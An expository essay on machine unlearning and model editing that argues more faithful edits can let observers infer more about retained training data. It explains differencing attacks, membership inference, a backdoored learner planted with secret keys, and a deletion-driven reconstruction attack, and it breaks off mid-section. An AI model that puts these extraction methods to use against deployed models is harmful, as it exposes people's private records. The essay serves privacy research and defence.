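# Why more faithful model edits can expose more about what the model still contains

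## What a faithful edit is and what it can expose

A model edit is a change to a trained machine-learning model that is meant to remove or alter one thing, the target, and leave everything else as it was. The target may be a set of training examples, a fact or a capability. Everything the model should keep is the retained content. Engineers edit large models because retraining them from scratch costs too much, and they call an edit faithful when its result is close to an ideal. In some settings, a more faithful edit is less safe in one respect, because it lets an observer infer more about the retained content, which may include data from people who never asked for any change.

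### Three kinds of edit and their ideals

Unlearning removes training examples, and much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still in dispute. Scrapping a whole model over one request would also be extreme when thousands of other people's data went into it. Suppose a hospital has trained a model on 10,000 patient records and one patient wants their record removed. The ideal is perfect retraining, in which the hospital trains the model again from scratch on the other 9,999.

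*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) defines exact unlearning. Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset, x the record to delete and R the unlearning algorithm. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every x in D, R(D, A(D), x) has the same probability distribution as A(D \ {x}), the model trained without x. The definition compares distributions because training usually involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two training runs on the same records produce different models. An approximate method is faithful to the extent that its distribution is close to that of retraining without x.

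Knowledge editing changes a fact in a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered the weights of one layer so that a language model would place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. They then checked whether the model gave the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. These criteria are now usually called success (or reliability), generalization and locality. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates locality with an edit that makes Claudia Sheinbaum the president of Mexico. After the edit, the model should still answer Paris when asked for the capital of France.

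Locality compares the edited model with the original, even where the original is wrong. *KLOD* (2026), for example, scores it as the share of predicted tokens on unrelated prompts that match between the two models. Under the standard of perfect retraining, a model may give new answers to questions unrelated to the deleted data, and this is not a fault. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states both ideals for unlearning in language models, unchanged answers outside the forget set and closeness to a retrained model, and the two can conflict.

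For a knowledge edit there is usually no retrained model to compare against, since nobody has a corpus in which the Space Needle is in Paris. Often the right result is also undefined. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask what a model should output after an edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, since both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. To get a firm standard, they had to use a small artificial setting. They generated sentences from a database of facts, trained a language model on them, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave exact probabilities against which they could compare the edited model's.

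Capability removal removes a model's competence in a whole domain. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, and Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. During training, they steered learning from the unwanted material into a reserved set of weights, and afterwards they set those weights to zero. Their ideal is a model that performs badly on the removed domain and well on everything else.

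Comparisons with retraining are rare here, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides one. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text that their filters had flagged as dual-use biology. Even this is a rough standard, because the stronger filter deliberately erred towards removing too much, cutting 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the filtered models repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same amount of training. Bogen and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty. Retraining can leave out particular documents, but a concept such as how to make a toxic molecule is a pattern across many documents, and a model may learn it from those that remain.

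"Faithful" means less for facts and capabilities than for training examples. For facts and capabilities, it means only that the edited model scores well on the chosen test prompts, so an edit can pass every test and still have changed something nobody checked.

### The target and the rest

Whether an observer can recover the target is a separate question from whether the observer can learn more about the retained content than before. People easily confuse the two, and most research on unlearning has dealt with the target. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, list seven earlier papers on attacks against unlearned models and mark all seven as analysing the forgotten data and none as analysing the retained data.

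Retained content deserves attention in its own right. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who deletes her data can weigh the risk to herself and accept it, whereas the people who stay have made no such choice. Here, exposure means how much better an observer can infer retained content because of the edit. It excludes anything the observer could already infer from the unedited model. It also excludes residues, the traces of the target that a clumsy edit leaves behind, unless they help someone infer retained content.

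When the retained content is training data, an observer can attempt membership inference or, more ambitiously, reconstruction. In membership inference, the observer has a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried this on hospital discharge data, where membership alone is sensitive because it shows that someone was a patient. In reconstruction, the observer has no record and must produce the training data. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem.

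Reconstruction is harder than membership inference, and success at membership inference does not in general make reconstruction possible. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove that it does when the attacker designs the distribution that the data come from. The attacker then has a finite list of candidates, runs the membership test on each and keeps those that pass. For n training records and a small failure parameter δ, the list has n²/δ entries, and the test may wrongly accept a non-member with a probability of at most the order of δ²/n². With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, that means ten million candidates and about one false alarm per hundred million non-members tested. A test that wrongly accepted one non-member in a thousand would return some ten thousand false records along with the thousand real ones.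 Membership tests on language models are far less accurate than the proof requires. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to a billion parameters and got scores below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What observers may have

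A customer who signs up after an update sees only the edited model, while someone with access before and after the update can compare the two versions. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-View Inference Attack* that such access is quite ordinary, since a person who asks for deletion has good reason to query the model before and after to check that the company complied. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later an edited version, anyone who kept the old copy has both. Xue and colleagues measure the advantage as the information about membership in both models' outputs together, minus the information in one model's outputs. The important question is how much a second view adds, since it can never lower the total.

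An observer may also see a long series of versions and influence the deletions. Cianfarani and Cohen illustrate this with two innocent users. Alice watches a public model through several updates and asks for deletion only after it begins to repeat her personal data. Bob has to decide before the company processes everyone's requests and publishes the final weights, so he can't respond to the result. Only Alice's requests are adaptive. An attacker can use the same freedom to probe the dataset. Cohen and colleagues first consider an attacker who fixes the whole sequence of deletions in advance. They then let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the latest output, and finally let the attacker also choose which records to control as the process unfolds.

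The observer's form of access also matters. With query access, or black-box access, the observer submits inputs and reads outputs, while white-box access includes the weights. Fu and colleagues assume query access, as do Xue and colleagues. Xue's observer knows the model's architecture and the training and unlearning procedures, while Fu's knows none of these and works from a separate, broadly similar dataset.

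### A mean, a median and a case in between

What an edit exposes can depend heavily on the kind of model, as statistics simple enough to compute by hand show. Each statistic can be treated as a model trained on a list of numbers, one per person. The edit is then perfect retraining, which means deleting a number and computing the statistic again.

Five people supply 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the exact mean is 6. The person who supplied the 10 withdraws, and the mean becomes 5. In general, if n values have mean m and someone deletes the value x, the new mean is (nm − x)/(n − 1), here (30 − 10)/4. The person who withdrew could have computed the 5 from the old mean, the count and their own value, so they learn nothing new about the other four numbers from seeing it. They can work out that those numbers add up to 20, but so do 1, 3, 7 and 9. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors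 and Trained Models* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can recover the exact training data from a model if other datasets would give the same model.

The target is much less protected. An outsider who knows the count and sees both means can compute the deleted number: 5 × 6 − 4 × 5 = 10. This is the well-known differencing attack. The outsider also learns the sum of the other four numbers, and if there had been only two people to begin with, that sum would be the other person's number. The mean protects those who stay only against an observer who already knew the deleted value. Cohen and colleagues include this condition in their definition of safety for undeleted data, which requires that the observer be able to simulate all the later outputs from the first output and the deleted values alone. An exact sum, which is the mean without the division, meets this definition.

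The exact median fails, as their example with 23 people shows. Ten people supply 0, twelve supply 1, and one supplies a hidden value w, which is either 1/4 or 3/4. The median is the twelfth value in order of size, which is 1 for either value of w. Now one of the people who supplied a 1 withdraws. The two middle values of the remaining 22 are w and 1, and the lower-median rule returns the lower one, w. The person who withdrew now learns somebody else's number, when before they could only guess between two possibilities. The more common rule of averaging the two middle values also reveals w, because the result (w + 1)/2 is 0.625 if w is 1/4 and 0.875 if w is 3/4.

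In this case a less faithful edit would have protected the person who stayed. If the curator had ignored the request and kept publishing 1, w would have remained hidden, though the published answer would have been one place off in the ordering. One could object that publishing an exact median already reveals one person's value before anyone deletes anything. Cohen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and illustrate it with an extreme rule that publishes nothing while the dataset is full and the entire dataset as soon as one record is deleted. They answer with a theorem about a task that a curator can perform once with strong privacy, but that reveals almost all the data over a series of faithful deletions.

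The same algorithm can behave like the mean for one deletion and like the median for the next. Cohen and colleagues show this with k-means clustering, which sorts points into k groups, each around a centre that is the mean of its members. Suppose the groups are 1, 2, 3, 6, with centre 3, and 7, 9, 12, with centre 9.33. If the owner of the 7 withdraws, no point changes groups, and the new right-hand centre can be calculated from the old one, the size of the group and the deleted 7. If the owner of the 12 withdraws, the right-hand centre drops to 8. The 6 is now nearer to that centre than to its own, so it changes groups, and the centres settle at 2 and 7.33. An observer who knows the group sizes can then use the old and new left-hand centres to compute 4 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 6, which is another person's value. Cohen and colleagues explain how an attacker can usually work out the sizes from the movement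 of the centres, and in their simulations a single point changed groups in this way several times in a run.

In every case, the edit was perfect and the person who withdrew knew the deleted value. So what determines whether a faithful edit behaves like the mean or the median?

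## What algorithmic stability says about an edit

How much a faithful edit exposes depends partly on the learner's algorithmic stability, which is how little its output changes when one training example changes or disappears. A perfectly faithful edit matches retraining without the deleted records, so if the learner barely responds to any one person's record, the edited model will barely reflect any one person whose record remains. How much this protects those people depends on whether stability is measured by changes in the model's errors or by changes in the whole distribution of models that training might produce.

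### Stable errors and stable distributions

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined uniform stability in order to predict how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Let A be the learner, S a dataset of n examples, and S\i the same dataset without example i. Let ℓ(A_S, z) be the loss, or error, of the trained model on an example z. The learner has uniform stability β if, for every S, every i and every possible z,

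|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_{S\i}, z)| ≤ β.

Replacing an example, which amounts to one removal and one addition, changes the loss by at most 2β.

β shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a large family of learners, those that choose the function g that minimizes the average loss plus a penalty λ‖g‖² on complicated functions. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the model's prediction and changes by at most σ per unit change in the prediction. It also assumes that the kernel k, the similarity function that defines the available functions, satisfies k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every input x. Then β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn). For example, a support vector machine is a standard classifier with σ = 1. If it is trained on the hospital's 10,000 records with κ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the bound is 1/(2 × 0.01 × 10,000) = 0.005, so removing any one patient changes the loss on any possible patient by at most 0.005.

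The bound holds because one patient contributes only 1/n of the average loss, and the penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so removing the patient cannot move its minimum far. The chosen function moves by at most σκ/(2λn), a prediction by at most κ times that, and the loss by at most σ times the change in the prediction. The proof keeps the weight of each remaining record at 1/n, so its comparison model is the one retrained with λ larger by one part in 9,999. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their training is not convex. It is also useless for a loss that counts wrong classifications, since β can then only be 0 or 1.

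Total variation (TV) stability concerns the model itself. Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, call a randomized learner ρ-TV-stable if, for any datasets S and S′ of which one has a single extra example,

TV(A(S), A(S′)) = sup over events E of |P(A(S) ∈ E) − P(A(S′) ∈ E)| ≤ ρ.

An event can be anything an observer might check, such as whether the third weight is positive. If an observer initially thinks a record is equally likely to have been in the data or not, then after seeing the model they can guess correctly with probability at most (1 + ρ)/2, which is 50.5% for ρ = 0.01.

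Differential privacy (DP) limits ratios of probabilities. A learner is (ε, δ)-DP if, for any S and S′ that differ in one example and any event E,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ.

(ε, δ)-DP with δ = 0 is called pure DP. Limiting total variation to at most ρ is equivalent to (0, ρ)-DP, and *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) also uses this equivalence. Pure ε-DP limits total variation to at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1. A mechanism in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) can reach this limit. If total variation is at most ρ and losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss on any example changes by at most ρB.

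None of these implications holds in reverse. Bousquet and Elisseeff consider only deterministic learners, which always produce the same model from the same data. If removing a record changes such a model at all, even in the tenth decimal place, the total variation is 1. The support vector machine above can therefore have a very stable loss and the worst possible TV stability.

TV stability does not imply pure DP either. Consider an algorithm that picks one of n training records at random and publishes it as the "model". Removing a record changes the output distribution by only 1/n in TV distance, so the algorithm is very TV-stable when n is large, yet it always publishes someone's full record. It doesn't satisfy pure DP for any finite ε, because a record can be published only if it is in the data.

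One of Ullah and colleagues' algorithms, ordinary stochastic gradient descent, resembles this lottery. It improves a model in T steps, each using a random batch of m examples. Their settings make T × m equal to ρn when each batch holds more than one example. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, training draws about 100 examples in total. Training never uses most records, so removing one seldom matters, but nothing hides the records it does use. Ullah and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm may not protect privacy well. Their other algorithm adds random noise at every step and is differentially private.

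### What a stable loss leaves open

Uniform stability limits the size of a change, but an observer with exact numbers can learn from very small changes. When one person leaves a group of n people whose values lie between 0 and 1, the exact mean moves by at most 1/(n − 1), but the differencing attack still recovers that person's value.

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) prove that a learner can have a stable loss and still reveal almost perfectly who was in its training data. They call a learner stable if replacing a training example changes the loss on that example only slightly on average. They turn any such learner with a bounded loss and a finite set of inputs into a subverted version that shares k secret keys with an attacker. Each key turns a training input into an odd-looking query and fixes an agreed answer to it. The subverted model gives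 the agreed answers to queries made from its training records and behaves normally on all other inputs. To test whether a person was in the data, the attacker converts that person's record into queries and checks whether the model gives the agreed answers.

The attacker's advantage, the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false ones, is 1 − μ − 2^(−bk), where b is the number of bits in a label and μ is the small chance that a fresh draw from the population is already in the training set. The stability measure worsens by at most knB/2^d + μ, where d is the number of bits in an input and B is the largest possible loss. With n = 10,000 records, 64-bit inputs, yes-or-no labels, k = 20 keys and B = 1, and leaving μ aside, the test raises a false alarm about once in a million tries and the stability measure worsens by about 10⁻¹⁴. Yeom and colleagues also trained deep image classifiers on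 data that included such query-and-answer pairs. They could then identify which records were in the training set, and the classifiers lost very little accuracy.

An honest developer would not plant secret queries, so the theorem does not describe ordinary models. It also depends on averaging over randomly drawn test examples, which almost never coincide with a secret query. Uniform stability covers every possible example, so a change in the loss on a secret query would count. But a uniformly stable learner could still write its training records into the ninth decimal place of its predictions, because that hardly changes any loss.

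Differential privacy does limit such leaks, because its guarantee applies to every event an observer could check. Yeom and colleagues prove that pure ε-DP keeps the attacker's advantage at or below e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. Once ε is above 0.69, this bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the advantage. The advantage also cannot exceed the total variation distance between the outputs on two datasets that differ in one example, which gives a tighter bound of 0.46 for ε = 1.

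### Bounds on what the releases reveal

Let D be a dataset that includes a retained record r, and let D′ be D without r. The observer wants to know which of the two the company holds. The bounds on edits below are new derivations from the definitions, not published theorems, but each step is elementary.

Suppose first that the company trains a model, deletes the target x, and trains again from scratch with fresh randomness. If it holds D, the observer sees one model from A(D) and, independently, one from A(D \ {x}). If it holds D′, the models come from A(D′) and A(D′ \ {x}). We can bound the difference between these two pairs by swapping one release at a time. Replacing A(D) with A(D′) changes the probability of any event by at most ρ, since only r differs, and replacing A(D \ {x}) with A(D′ \ {x}) adds at most another ρ. The pairs therefore differ by at most 2ρ in total variation. With k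 deletions there are k + 1 releases, so the bound is (k + 1)ρ. If D′ contains a different value of r instead of lacking r, every ρ becomes 2ρ.

Under pure DP, each release multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k + 1 releases multiply it by at most e^((k+1)ε). More generally, k uses of an (ε, δ)-DP mechanism are together (kε, kδ)-DP, a rule that *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* credits to Dwork and colleagues. These bounds also hold when an attacker chooses each deletion after seeing the earlier outputs, as long as the requests depend on the hidden data only through those outputs.

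For many releases, these sums are loose upper bounds. If a learner is ρ-TV-stable, k + 1 independent releases differ by at most 1 − (1 − ρ)^(k+1), which has the same form as the slack term in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). With ρ = 0.01 and 100 releases, the simple sum is 1, which rules out nothing, while the sharper expression gives 0.63. For pure DP with ε = 0.1, the simple sum over 100 releases is ε = 10. The sharper analysis in that paper reduces this to about 5.8, if one accepts a slack δ of one in a million.

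A developer cannot avoid the growth by making ρ arbitrarily small. Ullah and colleagues prove that, on some problems, every ρ-TV-stable learner has excess error of at least order 1/(ρn), where n is the number of training records, with this bound capped at the error of a learner that ignores its data. A useful learner for such problems therefore needs ρ to be at least of order 1/n, so the simple sum reaches 1 after at most on the order of n releases.

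Now suppose that the edit is imperfect. Write U(D) for the distribution of the edited model when the company started from D, and suppose that U(D) is always within τ of perfect retraining in total variation. To get from U(D) to U(D′), go first to A(D \ {x}), which costs at most τ, then to A(D′ \ {x}), which costs at most ρ, and finally to U(D′), which costs at most τ again:

TV(U(D), U(D′)) ≤ ρ + 2τ.

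This bound gets looser as fidelity falls, but an upper bound only limits how much an edit can expose. It cannot show whether a faithful edit or a careless one exposes more. For example, if a company answers every deletion request by publishing a model with all its weights at zero, the edit is about as unfaithful as possible, but the edited model reveals nothing about r.

That takes a lower bound, and the same three steps in a different order provide one. Let g be the total variation between the two retrained models, A(D \ {x}) and A(D′ \ {x}). Then

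TV(U(D), U(D′)) ≥ g − 2τ.

This bound rises as the edit becomes more faithful. In the median example, the first release is the same for both possible datasets, but the retrained medians always differ, so g = 1. Any editor within τ = 0.1 of retraining must therefore let an observer distinguish the two datasets with a total variation of at least 0.8, up from zero before the edit. When the learner is TV-stable and the datasets differ only in whether they contain one record, g is at most ρ, so the lower bound on exposure from a single edit is close to zero. A more faithful edit has to expose more only where retraining would respond strongly to a retained record.

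Both bounds require fidelity in total variation, but engineers often measure something else. In *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, for instance, Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) edit a selected subset of a model's parameters and bound the gap between the edited and retrained models in a chosen quantity such as test loss. Two models can have almost equal test losses but different weights. If editing and retraining are both deterministic and produce different weights, τ = 1 for an observer who sees the weights, and both bounds are vacuous.

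### Equally faithful editors can expose different amounts

Retraining after every deletion request wastes computing time if the company's existing model would have been a plausible result of training without the deleted record. To save that time, Ullah and colleagues ask how often an editor can keep the old model and still be exactly faithful.

Suppose that training on the full dataset produces model a, b or c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that training without the target produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Independent retraining draws a new model from the second distribution, which changes the company's model 65% of the time. A different editor keeps the company's model if it is b or c. If it is a, the editor keeps it with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to c. The results follow the second distribution exactly, since a has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, b stays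 at 0.3, and c has probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. This editor changes the model only 10% of the time, and no exact editor can change it less often, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1.

A coupling is a rule that links the old model with the new one and gives each the right distribution. A maximal coupling changes the model as rarely as possible. In real training nobody can list the probabilities, so Ullah and colleagues' editors check the training record instead. For the version without noise, the company saves the batches and the intermediate models. To delete an example, the editor finds the first batch that contained it and resumes training from that step on the remaining data. If no batch contained it, the editor keeps the old model. Over k insertions and deletions, the chance that the editor has to recompute is at most 2kρ.

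In the version with noise, the editor checks each saved step and keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of its density without the deleted example to its density with it, capped at 1. At the first rejection, the editor reflects the step about the midpoint of the old and new averages and retrains from there. The chance of recomputing is at most kρ√T/4, so this coupling is not maximal. In *One-Shot Federated Model Editing for Device Dynamics at the Edge*, Tao, Yin and colleagues (2026) adapt the approach to vehicles that contribute to a shared model and then drive away. They require the edited model and all stored intermediate results to have the same distribution as after retraining, so that errors do not accumulate over any number of edits. Only a fraction of membership changes, of the order of ρ, triggers any work.

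The lottery shows how much the choice between reuse and retraining can matter for privacy. Suppose 50 of 100 people withdraw one after another in an order fixed in advance. Under independent retraining, the company draws a new record from those that remain after each withdrawal. The chance that a given person who stays never appears in any of the 51 releases is (99/100) × (98/99) × … × (49/50) = 0.49, so the process exposes that person's record with a probability of 51%. Under reuse, the company keeps the published record until its owner withdraws, then draws another. Each release still has exactly the distribution that retraining would give. But once the company publishes the record of someone who stays, that record remains published, so the chance that it ever appears equals its chance of being the final release, which is 1/50, or 2%.

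Stability bounds do not predict this difference. For an editor that reuses the old model as often as possible, the two pairs of releases agree wherever the distributions A(D), A(D \ {x}), A(D′) and A(D′ \ {x}) all overlap, which gives an upper bound of 3ρ. Independent retraining has a smaller upper bound, 2ρ, even though it exposes more in the lottery. Reuse can also reveal something about the target. With Ullah and colleagues' noiseless algorithm, an observer who sees the model change after a deletion can infer that training had used the deleted record.

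Keeping the releases dependent on each other does not by itself protect the records. Cohen and colleagues describe an algorithm, which they call somewhat artificial, that ignores its data and publishes a random string of bits, z. When someone asks for deletion, it picks one of the remaining records, y, and publishes z ⊕ y, a string with a 1 wherever z and y differ. If z is 1011 and y is 0110, the second release is 1101. Each release on its own is uniformly random, so the edited release has exactly the same distribution as a retrained one. But an observer who kept the first release can compute 1011 ⊕ 1101 = 0110, the complete record of someone who did not request deletion. Independent retraining would have published two unrelated random strings and revealed nothing.

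Fidelity fixes each release's marginal distribution, which is its distribution given the data. What an observer with access before and after the edit can learn depends on the joint distribution, which also describes how the releases relate to each other. The bit-string attack remains possible even if the company's internal state must match retraining, because the observer still remembers z after the company overwrites it with the new string.

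### What an editor can add without the retained data

The source of an editor's information also matters. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies forget-only editors, which see only the trained model and the examples to delete. If two datasets produce the same distribution of trained models, such an editor must produce the same distribution of edited models from both, because it cannot distinguish the datasets. If the distributions of trained models are close, those of the edited models are at least as close. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Processing a signal, with or without added randomness, cannot create information about its source.

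Applied to exposure, the inequality gives a further bound, again derived from the definitions. Let R be the retained data, M₀ the first model and M₁ the edited one. Once M₀ and the target x are known, M₁ depends only on the editor's own randomness. Hence

I(R; M₀, M₁ | x) = I(R; M₀ | x),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An observer who has the whole first model and knows the target learns nothing further about the retained data from the edited model. In terms of stability, the pair of releases differs between D and D′ by at most ρ, against 2ρ for independent retraining, and the bound stays at ρ after any number of forget-only edits. Such edits also meet Cohen and colleagues' definition of safety for undeleted data.

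This protection depends on what the observer already knows and what access they have to the model. An observer who does not know the target may learn it from the edit and can then use it to infer the rest of the data, just as knowing one person's value reveals the other's when a published mean covers only two people. The protection can also fail for an observer who can only query the model. The weights of M₀ may contain details about retained records that never appear in its answers, and a forget-only edit could make them appear. The observer would then see more than before, even though the editor had added no information to the model.

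The inequality also bears on a theorem by Xue and colleagues, which is too strong as a general statement. They state that access to both models reveals extra membership information exactly when an edit changes the model's behaviour differently on training records and on other records. Such a difference adds information only if the observer could not have predicted it from the original model. Suppose an edit halves every confidence score. Models tend to be more confident on their training records, so those scores fall further. But anyone with the original scores could have halved them, so access to the edited model adds no information.

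A forget-only editor cannot always match retraining for the median, though it has no such problem with the exact mean. Its input is the same for both values of the hidden number, so its output distribution must be the same too. With g = 1, the lower bound above becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2τ, so for at least one of the two values, the editor's output distribution is at least 0.5 from retraining's in total variation. Radić and colleagues derive general results from such collisions, including lower bounds on how much a model must memorize for forget-only editing to work.

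The information a faithful edit reveals about retained data can therefore come from the first model together with the target, or from the retained data themselves. Independent retraining reads the retained data after every request, and Ullah and colleagues' noiseless editor reads them whenever a deleted example had been in a batch. An attacker who can trigger deletions can make such an editor read the data repeatedly.

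## How repeated faithful deletions can reveal the remaining data

When an editor reads the retained data after every deletion, each request can reveal more about the people who stay. Cohen and colleagues proved in February 2026 that, for one specially designed task, an attacker who deletes a small number of their own records can recover almost everyone else's. The attacker sees every version the curator publishes and already knows the deleted records, so anything new they learn is about the retained data.

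### What the theorem states

In the version they presented at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC) in June 2026, Cohen and colleagues ask whether there is a task that a curator can perform privately on fixed data, but not once people can delete their records. Showing that one algorithm fails would not settle the question, because a better one might succeed. Suppose a curator publishes the number of smokers with random noise added and, after a deletion, the number of diabetics with the same noise. Each figure is private on its own, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise. The curator could fix this by using fresh noise for the second figure. The theorem concerns a task that no algorithm can perform privately once deletions are allowed.

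Let n be the size of the dataset. The task has two properties:

1. If the data never change, an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm solves the task on any dataset with high probability, and both ε and δ shrink towards zero as n grows.
2. An attacker needs only ω(1) records, b₁, …, b_r. For every dataset D that contains them and every algorithm A that solves the task, the outputs A(D), A(D \ {b₁}), A(D \ {b₁, b₂}) and so on, until all r records are gone, let the attacker reconstruct almost all of D.

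The notation ω(1) means that the number of controlled records must grow without limit as n grows, but can grow arbitrarily slowly. "Almost all" means that the share of records the attacker gets wrong shrinks to zero. The attacker can fix the order of deletions in advance, so the attack does not require choosing requests based on earlier outputs.

The proof uses faithful editing only to ensure that each new output is accurate for the remaining data. An unfaithful editor whose outputs were equally accurate would expose just as much. A curator who retrains an algorithm that always outputs zero is perfectly faithful and reveals nothing, but does not solve the task. The danger therefore comes from keeping a useful answer up to date, which perfect retraining also does when the original algorithm was useful.

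### Why accurate counts give the data away

The attack works by obtaining many approximate counts. A counting query names a group and asks how many of its members are in the dataset. Suppose there are four possible records, numbered 1 to 4, and the secret dataset contains 2 and 3. The attacker asks about four groups:

| Group | Members in the secret dataset | Published answer, with noise |
|---|---|---|
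| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1, 4 | 0 | 0.2 |

To test for record 2, the attacker adds the answers for the groups that contain it, subtracts the others and halves the result: (2.3 + 1.3 − 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 1.3. This is closer to 1 than to 0, so the attacker concludes that record 2 is present. The same rule gives 0.8 for record 3 and 0.2 for record 4. Record 1 is in every group, so the attacker instead subtracts the first answer from half the sum of all four, which gives 0. All four conclusions are correct despite the noise.

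Dwork and Yekhanin proved in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (2008) that n queries of this kind are enough to attack a database of n bits. One query covers everybody, and each of the others covers half of them. If the error in every answer is well below √n, the attacker recovers all but a vanishing share of the bits in time of order n log n. An earlier attack by Dinur and Nissim needed about n log² n random queries. Dwork and Yekhanin's queries are the same for every database, so Cohen and colleagues could later write them into the task itself.

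The threshold of √n comes from the way the errors combine. To recover one record, the attacker adds or subtracts n answers and divides by n/2. If the errors have a typical size E and varying signs, they add up to about E√n, and dividing by n/2 leaves an error of about 2E/√n. If E is less than √n/4, this error is less than 1/2, which is too small to cause a wrong conclusion.

The errors might instead add up for particular records, but they cannot do so for many records at once. By Parseval's identity, which relates the size of a signal to the size of its Fourier coefficients, the squared errors in the recovered bits total at most 4E², where E² is the mean squared error of the answers. This total excludes the one record that is in every group. Each wrong bit adds at least 1/4 to the total, so the attacker gets at most 16E² + 1 bits wrong. This explicit bound is a new derivation from Dwork and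 Yekhanin's argument. For about a million records (2²⁰), it allows about 1,600 wrong bits, or 0.15%, when the typical error E is 10. It allows 15% when E is 100 and guarantees nothing when E is 256.

### How deletions force the answers

A curator who wants to protect privacy would not answer n such queries accurately, so the attacker has to make the curator answer them during a task that looks harmless. Cohen and colleagues take this method from *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2021), which studied curators that publish a new output whenever a record arrives.

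In one of the tasks Jain and colleagues study, a curator reports the number of cases of the most common medical condition. A single private report needs an error of only about 1/ε. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 30 have diabetes and 60 have asthma. An attacker adds 100 records of people with diabetes alone, and the report rises to about 130, which reveals that about 30 of the original patients have diabetes. The attacker then adds 100 records with asthma but no diabetes, so that each condition has 100 extra cases. Another 100 such asthma records raise the report to about 260, which reveals that about 60 of the original patients have asthma. With enough conditions, the attacker can learn so many of these counts that any curator who keeps the whole series of T reports private must make errors of order T^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

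Cohen and colleagues study deletions instead of additions, and how they affect the people who stay. Their first task, CountMod, uses a dataset of numbers from 1 to n, with repeats allowed. The curator must report approximately how many of these numbers have a count that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Removing a record changes the count of only one number, so the correct answer changes by at most 1. A curator can therefore publish one report privately with an error of about 1/ε, however large n is.

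The attacker controls 3n copies of every number, which means 12 copies of each in the case with four possible records. To ask how many of records 1 and 2 are in the secret dataset, they delete two copies of each:

| Number | Attacker's copies | Secret copies | Total | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

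Only the number 2 has remainder 2, so the correct report is 1, which is also the answer to the attacker's question. In general, a number in the chosen group has remainder 2 if it is in the secret dataset and 1 if it is not. A number outside the group has remainder 1 or 0, so it never adds to the reported count. The attacker then deletes a third copy of 1 and of 2. This leaves 9 copies of each, again a multiple of three, so the attacker can ask about another group.

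The four queries in the example take 30 deletions. For larger datasets, the attacker controls 3n² records to recover n/2 secret records. With n = 1,000, the attacker controls three million records to recover 500. The attack shows that repeated deletion can defeat every sufficiently accurate algorithm for CountMod, but few attackers could control so much of a dataset.

### Reducing the number of controlled records

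Most of those deletions serve only to specify the next query. Dwork and Yekhanin's queries are the same for every database, so Cohen and colleagues put the list of queries into the definition of a new task. The attacker chooses a query from the list using placeholder records called stars. The curator estimates the number of stars, divides by 3k and rounds to the nearest whole number i, then must give an approximate answer to query i about the other records. Any i counts as correct if it results from an estimate that is off by at most k.

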